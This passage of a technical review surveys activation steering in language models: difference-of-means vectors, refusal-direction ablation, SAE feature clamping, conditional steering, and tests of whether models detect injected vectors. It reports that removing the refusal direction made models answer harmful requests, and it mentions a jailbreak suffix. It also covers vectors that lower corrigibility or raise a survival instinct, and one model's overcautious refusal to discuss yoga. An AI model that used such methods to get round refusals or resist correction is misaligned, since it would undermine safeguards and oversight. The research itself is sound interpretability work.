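Im and Li found that principal components steered Llama 2 much less well than the difference of means, and explained that the direction of greatest variance can be nearly perpendicular to the behavior's direction. But their formula leaves out the original method's sign reversal, so the result may not apply to that method. Similarly, the vector Im and Li label inference-time intervention is a classifier's direction, which Li and colleagues had tried and rejected in favor of the difference of means.

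Used as a classifier, the honesty vector correctly identified whether the instruction had asked for honesty in more than 90% of new examples. Zou and colleagues also used it to score a model's own words token by token. The dishonesty score rose when a model playing a student with a D- told the teacher that the grade was a B+, but it also rose when the model merely discussed the consequences of lying. A similar detector for immorality reacted to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. These detectors may respond to mentions of lying or violence as well as to the acts themselves.

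Adding the honesty vector made a model name Mount Everest as the highest mountain even when its prompt told it to lie, and subtracting the vector made an honest model say the highest mountain was in the United States. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, however, the fixed vector raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model only from 31.0% to 34.1%. A "contrast vector" raised it to 47.9%. This vector is computed separately for each input, as the difference between the model's activations with a prompt for truthfulness and with a prompt for untruthfulness, which more than triples the computation. Training a LoRA to reproduce such shifts raised accuracy to 42.3% with almost no extra computation when the model runs. The two methods that could adapt to the input therefore improved accuracy much more than the fixed vector did.

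Zou and colleagues also proposed four tests of a direction. A researcher can check whether it predicts the concept, add it and watch the behavior, remove it and see whether performance drops, or remove the concept and see whether putting the direction back restores performance. They ran the first three tests on directions for how pleasant a described situation is. The direction found by logistic regression, a standard way of training a probe, predicted pleasantness most accurately but hardly changed what the model wrote. The difference of means did best across the three tests.

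### Averaging many paired answers

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, combined the simplicity of activation addition with a larger dataset. (Later papers often cite this work under Panickssery's former name, Rimsky.) Each example is a question with two possible answers. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. To measure corrigibility, here meaning a willingness to accept such changes, the researchers run the model on the question with "A" attached and again with "B" attached. They record the activation at the letter each time, and average over all N questions q:

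v = (1/N) Σ [h(q, answer with the behavior) − h(q, answer without it)]

Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, so its content largely cancels out. The answer letters differ, but that difference also averages out if "A" is the target answer about as often as "B". Using hundreds of questions gives a less noisy vector than using a single pair of prompts. The researchers scale the vectors for different behaviors to a common length and add them at every token after the user's prompt. Making a vector takes less than five minutes on a single graphics processor.

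They tested seven behaviors on Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion weights. In the larger model, adding the corrigibility vector at a strength of 1 raised the average probability of choosing the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it at the same strength lowered the probability to 0.45. For answers that expressed a survival instinct, adding the vector raised the probability from 0.35 to 0.63, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.28. But the probability of sycophantic answers fell slightly whether they added or subtracted the vector.

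These tests used the same kind of question as the training data, so free text was a more demanding test. GPT-4 graded the smaller model's answers on a ten-point scale. At a strength of 1, corrigibility rose from 2.8 to 4.7, and sycophancy, which had barely moved in the multiple-choice test, rose from 0.6 to 1.3. Refusal stayed at 4.6 with steering in either direction. The researchers concluded that vectors from multiple-choice questions carry over to open conversation. This held for most of the behaviors, but a large effect in one format was a poor predictor of the effect in the other. Stronger steering also made the text worse.

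Cao and colleagues later objected that a model's continuation may not support the answer that a researcher attaches. Panickssery and colleagues had checked for this by letting the model continue after the answer letter. It typically went on to justify the answer, even when that meant agreeing with a user it would normally contradict. Cao's wealth-seeking example shows that this doesn't always happen, so it would be sensible to repeat the check for each new behavior.

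Steering also adds the same vector regardless of how much of the behavior is already present. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) emphasizes this limitation. In the worked example, adding (3, 2) to the polite text at (5, 3) gives (8, 5), well beyond any polite text in the data, so a strength that is too weak for one input can be too strong for another.

Researchers have since applied the subtraction to many other contrasts. For example, *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) takes activations on requests that include an instruction, subtracts activations on the same requests without it, and uses the difference to make the model follow constraints such as an output format.

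### Claims about control and claims about representation

All four papers claimed that steering controlled the models' outputs, and they showed that outputs changed in the intended direction, usually on average over a test set. Later work found that the effect of steering varied widely between inputs, which the averages had hidden. The papers also drew conclusions about what happens inside the models, and those conclusions need different evidence.

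Turner and colleagues made the most general claim, arguing that models represent features of a text as directions and that the direction for love versus hate stays roughly the same across many inputs. In their view, successful steering supports this more strongly than a probe can, because it shows that the model uses the information. But the hundreds of different "write code" vectors showed that successful steering alone doesn't identify the direction a model normally uses. A single pair of words is also weak evidence about how a model represents love.

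Li and colleagues concluded that LLaMA-7B has information about what is true even when it writes falsehoods, because their probes' accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than the truthfulness of the model's answers. The gap is partly an artifact, since a probe that chooses between "true" and "false" gets about half right by guessing, while a model that writes its own answers has no such baseline. They concluded more cautiously that truth occupies several dimensions. After finding the best truth direction in an attention head, they trained a second probe at right angles to it, and that probe also did better than guessing.

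Zou and colleagues used a truthfulness direction to choose answers to TruthfulQA questions, and were right up to 58.9% of the time. The same model scored 31.0% by the usual method of choosing the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. They called this gap dishonesty, but that interpretation is doubtful. A model trained on human writing can give a popular misconception a high probability simply because people often write it, which isn't the same as asserting something the model represents as false.

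Panickssery and colleagues found that, in the smaller Llama 2 model, activations for refusing and complying answers were mixed together at layer 9 and clearly separated at layer 10. A vector taken from layer 13 also worked at other layers, even better at some earlier ones, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Vectors computed from the base model, before its training as a chatbot, also steered the chat model, most strongly between layers 10 and 15. In ordinary responses, activations pointed along the refusal vector on phrases such as "I cannot help" and against it on a description of the forbidden act. These results suggest that the vectors correspond to representations that formed during pretraining and that the chat model still uses.

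The difference of means comes from activations on real texts, so it avoids the main weakness of an optimized vector. But it includes everything that differs between the two sets of texts. If the polite texts in the worked example were also longer, and the second entry tracked length, then (3, 2) would combine politeness and length. If steering with it made the model polite, we couldn't tell which part was responsible.

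## Removing, clamping and conditionally applying a direction

Adding a steering vector tests whether a direction is sufficient for a behavior. If adding the vector makes a rude model polite, the direction is sufficient for politeness, but the model may normally produce politeness through some other mechanism. To test whether the direction is necessary, a researcher has to remove it and see whether the behavior disappears.

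### Removing a direction

Directional ablation removes from an activation its component along a chosen direction:

h' = h − (h·u)u

Here u is the steering vector scaled to length 1, so h·u is how far h extends along it. In the worked example, v = (3, 2) has a length of about 3.61, so u is about (0.83, 0.55). The polite average (4, 2) extends about 4.44 along u, and subtracting 4.44u leaves about (0.31, −0.46). The rude average (1, 0) ends at the same point, because the two averages differed only by v. Unlike addition, ablation removes more from activations that extend farther along u and nothing from those at right angles to it.

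Removing a direction can show that the model never uses it. In the earlier gradient example, politeness was the first entry plus three times the second, and the second stayed near zero in real text. Adding (0, 1) raises politeness by 3, but removing that direction has almost no effect because real activations have almost no component along it.

The test is less reliable for a direction that only partly overlaps with the model's own. Ablating the gradient direction, (1, 3), from a polite activation of (4, 0) gives (3.6, −1.2), and politeness falls from 4 to 0. Nine-tenths of that drop comes from changing the second entry to −1.2, a value it never takes in real text. A removal with no effect is also ambiguous, because a model with two routes to a behavior can lose one route and still show the behavior.

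Setting the component to zero can also be the wrong way to remove a concept. Suppose again that all activations share an offset of (50, 0). Ablating (3, 2) then moves the rude average from (51, 0) to about (15.7, −23.5), far from the activations of any real text, even though the rude texts had no politeness to remove. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* warns that ablation can leave activations without a meaningful interpretation, and reports one model that produced nonsense as a result. One remedy is to set the component to its average on rude texts, which leaves the rude average unchanged.

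One can also ablate the direction and then add the vector back:

h' = h − (h·u)u + v

Clamping gives every activation the same component along u. It moves the polite text from (5, 3) to about (3.2, 1.8), whereas plain addition moved it to (8, 5).

### Refusal and a single direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested both removing and adding a refusal direction. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they computed one direction as the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. When they removed this direction, models that had refused nearly all harmful requests refused far fewer, and when they added it, the models refused harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga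 "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Much of refusal depended on a single number per activation, the component along one direction. This was surprising because refusal covers many subjects and developers train it into models with many examples, so it could have depended on a separate mechanism for each subject.

Some evidence suggests that a model also writes to this direction without steering. Arditi and colleagues found that a small Qwen model's activations had a much larger component along it on harmful requests than on harmless ones. A nonsense suffix that got the model to comply with harmful requests reduced this component to the level of harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length did not. The analysis covered only one suffix and one model, but it partly addresses the concern that steering may use directions the model does not otherwise use.

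What the direction represents is less clear. The subtraction compares two kinds of request, not refusals with answers, so the vector may represent "harm" or "danger", as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge. The yoga reply would fit that interpretation, since the model gave danger as its reason for refusing.

A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), compares 11 sets of refusals and finds distinct directions that share a large common component. Steering with the different directions produced similar refusal rates but different wording. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that removing one group of components late in a Gemma model reduced formal refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75% of replies. Another 15% changed the subject or softened the framing, and only 10% did neither. The single direction may therefore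 be what different kinds of refusal have in common, with other directions affecting their form.

### Sparse autoencoders and clamping

A difference of means requires a researcher to choose a concept and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of directions, called features, from a model's activations on ordinary text, without labels. It is a small separate network with two steps. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

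f_i(h) = ReLU(w_i·h + b_i)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of the features' directions d_i, each multiplied by its activity:

h ≈ b + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + …

With the features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (4, 2) can be reconstructed as 2.5 times the first plus 2.5 times the second. Training minimizes the squared error of such reconstructions plus a penalty on the features' total activity. Because of the penalty, most features are off for any given token.

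Clamping sets a feature to a chosen value c and leaves everything else in the activation alone:

h' = h + (c − f_i(h))d_i

Clamping the second feature to 10 adds 7.5 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (8.5, 8). If the feature were already at 10, the edit would add nothing. Clamping therefore adds the feature's direction with a strength that depends on the input. Clamping to zero switches the feature off, which differs from directional ablation when features overlap. Here it subtracts 2.5 times the second feature's direction, whereas ablation would subtract 4 times that direction, because the first feature also points partly along it.

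Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, but roughly 65% of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

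The researchers labeled features by reading the texts that activated them most. One feature's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also activated on references in other languages and on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers clamped this feature to 10 times its highest observed value, the model described itself as the bridge. Clamping a feature for code errors to a high value on correct code made the model invent an error message, and clamping it to a large negative value on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have given without the bug.

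These experiments test the labels, which the researchers had based on the inputs that activated each feature. Turning on a feature in contexts where it was normally off could have failed to produce a matching effect on the output.

In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to the clamped model for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would recommend spending $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic had not told the model to play a bridge or trained it further.

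The bridge label describes the feature less well when it is weakly active. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates by eye that the label fits under 10% of the feature's activations. Templeton and colleagues agree that weak activations are less specific and include other landmarks, but they argue that the strongest ones affect behavior most. Clamping the feature to 10 times its maximum doesn't settle this, because it shows how later layers respond to a level that no text in the data produced, and ordinary levels could have a different effect.

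The set of features also depends on the SAE. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest one, with about a million features, corresponds to 11 narrower features in the largest. The model could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. The model may therefore represent a concept even when an SAE has no feature for it.

A milder edit changes an activation only when its component along a direction goes past a set limit. Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting models' internals, hosts a demonstration built with Anthropic that caps a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's activations in this way. The site describes the capped model's replies as less harmful and less sycophantic.

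### Steering only when a condition holds

A refusal vector added to every input makes a model refuse everything. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a switch. A second direction c, the condition vector, decides whether the steering vector v goes in:

h' = h + g(h)αv

where g(h) is 1 if the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The projection is the part of h that lies along c. With c = (1, 0), the activation (4, 2) has the projection (4, 0) and a similarity of 0.89, while (1, 3) has the projection (1, 0) and a similarity of 0.32. At a threshold of 0.6, only the former gets the steering vector. The check can take place at an earlier layer than the edit, and once it succeeds, the vector goes into every later step of the response.

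For refusal, Lee and colleagues made c from 4,050 model-written harmful prompts and 4,050 ordinary instructions. They tested the switch on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. The table gives the share of prompts that three of the models refused before and after conditional steering.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
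| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

By comparison, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, which had extensive safety training, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones without steering.

The condition vector is in effect a probe, so its success doesn't show that the model itself uses c to recognize harm. Lee and colleagues searched for the combination of layer, threshold and comparison (above or below the threshold) that best separated the two sets of prompts. In Hermes 2 Pro, the best rule was to steer when the similarity fell below 0.048, so the harmful prompts were less aligned with the "harmful" vector than the harmless ones were. The test was also fairly easy, because the harmless prompts were general instructions. Harmless questions about dangerous subjects would be more likely to trigger steering by mistake.

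Conditions can be combined or negated. A model can be made to refuse if a prompt contains hate speech or asks for a legal opinion, or to refuse everything that isn't about health. Rules that confined a model to one category also worked on prompts from categories not used to make the vectors, such as gambling and financial advice. They worked better when the permitted category was very different from the rest. For example, a model confined to hate speech refused other subjects more reliably than one confined to legal opinions.

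More recent methods vary the strength of the edit instead of only turning it on or off. *GAPS* (2026) describes earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues (2025) in which a probe's output sets the strength at each token. Its own method also checks each entry of the activation and steers it only when its current value is more typical of the unwanted concept than of the wanted one. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) keeps the steering directions fixed and trains only the gates that set their strength at each layer.

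### Single neurons as steering vectors

Transformers already contain units that work much like conditional steering. A neuron is one of the internal units of an MLP. It computes a single number a(h) from the current activation, and the MLP's second matrix holds one fixed vector w for that neuron. The neuron's contribution to the residual stream is

h' = h + a(h)w

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows program, describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". The context determines the neuron's activation, a(h), which scales the vector w that the neuron adds to the residual stream. A model with billions of weights has hundreds of thousands of these pairs of gates and vectors, and obtaining them requires no additional training.

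Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons in open models, based on the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions of the neuron, and what its output vector contributes to the model's output. The chosen neurons' output vectors steered behavior about as well as trained methods did. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

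Many researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons because a single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs. Templeton and colleagues found a random sample of neurons much harder to interpret than a random sample of SAE features. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron's activity had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature's. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looks at neurons' outputs instead of their inputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires on seemingly unrelated inputs, but contributes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, and a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

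Two other groups argue for using neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire concluded in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that people can describe neurons briefly and predict when they fire. Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much to popularize SAEs, has shifted its priorities from breaking whole models into interpretable parts toward nearer-term safety work (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026).

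For studying representation, a neuron's output vector w has an advantage over an optimized steering vector. The model certainly writes along w, because w is part of its own weights, but how much it writes is uncertain. Researchers who steer with w bypass the neuron's gate by choosing their own multiple of w, which may be much larger than any the neuron produces.

### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

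Researchers have to make practical choices for all these edits. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* describes the usual way of choosing a layer and a strength as a manual sweep, in which researchers try many settings and keep the best.

The best layer for steering is usually near the middle of the model. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found the best refusal vectors about 40 to 60% of the way through three models. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract features there.

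An edit can be made at too early a layer, because a difference of means can capture a concept only after the model has computed it. In a Llama 2 chat model, for example, refusing and complying answers separated only at layer 10. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* found a similar progression in a Gemma model with 9 billion weights. The components most relevant to one kind of refusal concerned the content of the request at layer 9, such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions, and the language of refusal at layer 31, such as apologies and safety warnings.

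An edit can come too late in the model, leaving few layers to act on it. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) trained fixed vectors to reproduce a model's gains from reinforcement learning. Vectors at lower and middle layers recovered most of the gains, but those near the output recovered much less. When multiplied by the unembedding, the middle-layer vectors favored no particular words, while those near the output increasingly favored a few. A likely reason is that later layers can combine a middle-layer vector with the rest of the text, so its effects can vary with context. A vector near the output mostly makes the same words more likely in every context.

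Some researchers edit many layers instead of one. Later layers can counteract an earlier change, so *Compositional Activation Steering* applies its vectors at every layer. Any later layer can also write an ablated component back into the residual stream.

Steering requires choosing which token positions to take the vector from and which to apply it to. A vector for the model's response usually comes from the tokens just before or at the start of the answer, when the model has read the whole request. Lee and colleagues took their refusal vector from the opening words of refusing and complying answers, but averaged the condition vector over the whole prompt because the condition concerned what the user had asked. Activation addition edited activations only at the start of the prompt, contrastive activation addition edited only those after the prompt, and Cheng and colleagues edited those in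 both the prompt and the response. Editing at every token makes the effect more persistent but also changes how the model reads the request.

The main constraint on steering strength is the length of the activation, because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer reads it. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the steering vector is at right angles to it. Adding a steering vector of length 5 leaves the original content at 89% of its usual size after rescaling. A vector of length 10 leaves 71%, and one of length 50 leaves only 20%, so the later layers receive little besides the steering vector. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) analyzes pushes on single neurons in these terms, using the angle between the activation and the neuron's output vector to explain when a push controls a behavior and when it makes the output collapse.

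The *Neuron Persona Library* set strength this way when it pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down and asked the model "Who are you?" It started with pushes 1.25 times as long as a typical activation and, if the reply was incoherent, tried weaker ones, down to 0.5 times. In about 4% of replies, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. Replies under such strong pushes are also fragile, and about a third of them changed when the researchers changed only how they grouped the prompts for processing.

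Another way to avoid overwhelming an activation is to rotate it toward a direction without changing its length. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) lists several such methods. With ordinary addition, changing the strength can change which behavior appears as well as how strongly it appears, so researchers testing a range of strengths have to check both. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model toward four different tasks at four different strengths.

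## What the later layers do with an edit

A steering vector affects the text only through the layers after the one where it is added. Researchers have traced the vector's path through those layers, modeled how its effect grows with steering strength, and tested whether a model can report that someone has edited its activations.

### Tracing a vector with activation patching

Activation patching locates the parts of a model that produce a difference between two runs. A researcher runs the model under two conditions and stores each component's output, then repeats the first run with one component's output replaced by its output from the second. If the prediction moves toward that of the second run, the component carries part of the difference.

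The two runs compared in patching normally have different prompts. Cheng and colleagues instead used the same text in both runs, so that only the steering vector differed. They worked with small Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models, adding a refusal vector to make them refuse harmless requests and subtracting it to make them answer harmful ones. They kept the responses that steering had flipped and fed each one to the model with and without steering. Wherever the two runs predicted different next tokens, the researchers took the score of the steered run's token minus the score of the unsteered run's token. They then estimated how much each connection between two components, such as an attention head and a later MLP, contributed to the change in this difference between the runs. The models had between 8,790 and 195,865 such connections, too many to patch one by one, so they used gradients to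 make the estimates.

A circuit is a set of connections that together produce a behavior. To test one, Cheng and colleagues steered the model but held every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. Suppose the score difference is −4 without steering, 6 with full steering and 4.5 with only the circuit active. The circuit then recovers 8.5 of the 10 points added by full steering, or 85%. Circuits with 8 to 11% of the connections reached this level in all three models, while the connections outside them recovered almost nothing on their own.

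Vectors pointing in very different directions worked through nearly the same circuit. In two of the models, the researchers compared the difference-of-means vector with two vectors trained by gradients, one on desired responses and one on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Their cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. But about 90% or more of the connections in a small circuit for one vector also appeared in a larger circuit for another, and a circuit found with one vector carried most of the effect of the others.

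This is possible because later layers respond to only some of what a vector contains. In the earlier example, politeness was the first entry plus three times the second. The vectors (3, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but adding either one raises politeness by 3, so both have the same effect on any layer that responds only to politeness. However, Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal, and some of the shared connections may be common to any vector added at that layer.

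### What attention heads carry and where they look

An attention head scores each earlier token by taking the dot product of that token's key with a query computed from the current token. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, then uses those weights to average the earlier tokens' values.

Cheng and colleagues tested which of these steps steering depends on. At each token, they ran the model without steering, stored its attention weights, and made the steered model use them. They did the same for the values. In two more tests, they removed only the vector's direct contribution to the values or to the MLPs, leaving its indirect effects through other layers. The table shows how much of the steering effect each change removed, averaged over the three models and both kinds of request.

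| What the researchers froze or removed | Average loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 8.8 |
| Values | 64.0 |
| Direct contribution to the values | 47.0 |
| Direct contribution to the MLPs | 45.2 |

Subtracting the refusal vector made the Gemma model answer 80% of harmful requests. It still answered 74% with frozen attention weights, but only 6% with frozen values. So the vector mostly changes the information the attention heads carry and has little effect on which tokens they attend to.

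Simple arithmetic explains much of this result. Suppose a head gives two earlier tokens scores of 2 and 1, which become weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Adding the same vector at every token shifts both keys equally, so both scores rise by the same amount, say to 2.5 and 1.5. The weights depend only on the difference between the scores, so they don't change. The values also shift equally, so if each moves by (2, 0), their weighted average moves by (2, 0) whatever the weights are. This example omits the model's rescaling step, its encoding of word order and the change in the query. Any of these could change the weights, but they seem to matter little for refusal.

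Each head therefore converts the steering vector into its own nearly fixed output. When Cheng and colleagues multiplied these outputs by the unembedding, one Gemma head favored words such as "forbidding" and "prohibition". The method worked even for a steering vector that gave only meaningless strings when they multiplied it by the unembedding directly. Another head produced words about harm only after they reversed the sign of its output, so its effect opposed that of the other heads.

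Steering also worked without most of the vector's entries. Using gradients to choose which entries to keep, the researchers set 85% of them to zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama, and kept most of the effect. In Llama, a difference-of-means vector with only 9 of its 3,072 entries left lost about 5% of its success on a new set of harmful requests. Even deleting up to about 40% of the entries at random did little damage, which suggests that the vector carries its signal redundantly.

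### Why a steady push can produce a sudden change

If attention heads add much the same output whatever the text, each unit of steering strength might push the model's answer by a constant amount. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that this holds on the scale of log-odds. The odds of an answer are its probability p divided by 1 − p, and the log-odds L are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and in general

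p = 1/(1 + e^(−L))

Suppose the later layers read a concept with a linear detector, L = w·h + b. Adding αv to h changes L by α(w·v), and w·v is the same for every text. Take a model that gives an answer with log-odds of −4 when unsteered, and a vector that adds 2 for each unit of strength:

| Steering strength | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 1 | −2 | 11.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50.0% |
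| 3 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 98.2% |

The log-odds rise in equal steps, but the probability follows an S-curve. The first unit of steering strength adds 10 percentage points and the second adds 38, so a researcher who stopped at a strength of 1 might conclude that the vector was weak.

Bigelow and colleagues interpret this in terms of Bayes' rule, by which the log-odds of a hypothesis are its prior log-odds plus a term for the evidence. In their account, steering changes the prior, while examples in the prompt supply evidence. With N examples, the full formula is

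L = aα + b + γNᵏ

where a, b, γ and k are constants fitted to the model's answers. The exponent k is below 1 because each additional example adds less than the one before. Continuing the example with γ = 0.5 and k = 0.5, the unsteered model needs 64 examples to reach 50%, because 0.5 × √64 = 4. At a steering strength of 1, it needs only 16.

The researchers tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model yes-or-no questions about whether it would make statements typical of five personas, including a narcissist and a moral nihilist. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier answers in character. Formulas fitted at some steering strengths predicted the model's average answers at other strengths with a correlation of 0.98. They also predicted how many examples it took before the model adopted the persona, with a correlation of 0.97.

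Part of the S-shape is automatic, because a model's last step uses this same curve to convert score differences into probabilities. The more informative findings are that the score difference changed roughly in proportion to steering strength, and that the effects of steering and examples added together. The data don't show that steering changes a prior, since a fixed amount of extra evidence would give the same formula. The formula stopped fitting the data at high strengths, fitted averages better than individual answers, and did not apply to a small Phi model on which steering had no clear effect.

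### Asking a model whether it has been steered

Later layers might also detect that a steered activation does not fit the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models with concept injection, which combines ordinary steering with a question about the model's own state. Lindsey made a steering vector for each of 50 words by taking the activation just before the model's reply to a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, because otherwise it could have worked out the answer from its own writing.

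Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. With no injection, the released Claude models made no false reports in 100 trials. The vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Random vectors had to be about four times the usual length to produce any reports, and even then they did so in only 9 of 100 trials. When the prompt allowed the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still reported injections in 18% of trials, which suggests it wasn't claiming to detect something merely as an excuse to mention the word.

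In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to. The model usually said the word was an accident. If Lindsey had added the "bread" vector to the activations before the word, the model more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. Adding the vector after the word did not have this effect, so the model's reply depended partly on stored activations from before the word.

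The yes-or-no question is less reliable in small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning* reports that injections into Llama-3.1-8B raised the score of "Yes" as much for questions like "Can humans breathe underwater?" as for the question about injected thoughts.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran stricter controls on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At their best layers, Qwen reported injections in 54% of coherent responses and Llama in 32%, with no false reports in 80 control trials. But at many layers, Qwen was just as likely to report an injection when the question was about another model. Even at one of its better layers, when strongly steered, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections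 more often than it made either of these claims, so a bias toward "yes" explains only part of the result.

The models were much worse at naming what the researchers had injected. Correct answers peaked at 14% for Qwen and 13% for Llama, and when Qwen named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but can't identify it, and that correct names come from steering's usual effect of making a model mention the concept. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found a similar gap in models that process images as well as text. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of concept injections and 9% of random ones, but named the right concept in only 3.3% of trials. That rose to 8.7% when it was simply prompted for the first word that came to mind.

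### How a model detects an injection

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how a Gemma model with 27 billion weights detects injected vectors. They split its MLP computations into features, much as an SAE does for activations. Without an injection, a group of late "gate" features pushes the answer toward "No". An injected vector activates many weak features in the layers just after it, and these suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different early features, which act on a common set of gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their uninjected levels, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

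A single direction that favors "yes" can't fully explain how the model detects injected concepts. One experiment paired up concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between their two vectors, then the same difference with its sign reversed. For 23% of pairs, the model reported both injections. If detection depended on a single direction, only one of the two could have triggered it.

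Whether a model can detect an injected vector depends on its chat training. Before that training, the Gemma model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In an OLMo model with public versions from every stage of training, the ability to tell the two cases apart appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Other parts of chat training seem to suppress this ability. Ablating Gemma's refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false reports from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts at all. They also trained a single vector that, when present throughout, raised detection of other vectors by 75 percentage points without causing false reports.

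The prompt also affects how often a model detects an edit. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a Qwen model had to detect a vector that was applied earlier in the conversation and removed before it answered. According to Macar and colleagues, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how models might introspect.

Attention heads had little effect on detection in Gemma, but they matter when a model has to report where a vector was injected. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a concept vector at one of ten marked tokens and asked the model for its position. Three models averaged 44 to 66% correct, compared with 10% for guessing, but the concepts were selected because the models had located them well in earlier trials. With random vectors, accuracy was below chance. Using activation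 patching, the researchers found 32 heads in the middle layers that affect whether the model reports a position, and one or two later heads that help determine which position it reports. Forcing the later heads to attend to a different position often changed the answer to match. Attention patterns therefore matter here, unlike in refusal steering, because a vector added at a single token doesn't shift all the keys equally and so can draw attention to that token.

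Researchers disagree about whether any of this is introspection. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports evidence that models can't reliably tell an edit to their activations from a manipulation of their input, which would suggest that they have a general anomaly detector. Zou, Sun and colleagues argue that detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the model's report depends on that change through an internal route. Lindsey also requires the model to represent the fact that it is in a certain state, but acknowledges testing this only indirectly. The experimental evidence that later layers can detect an out-of-place activation is much stronger than the evidence that a model understands its own state.

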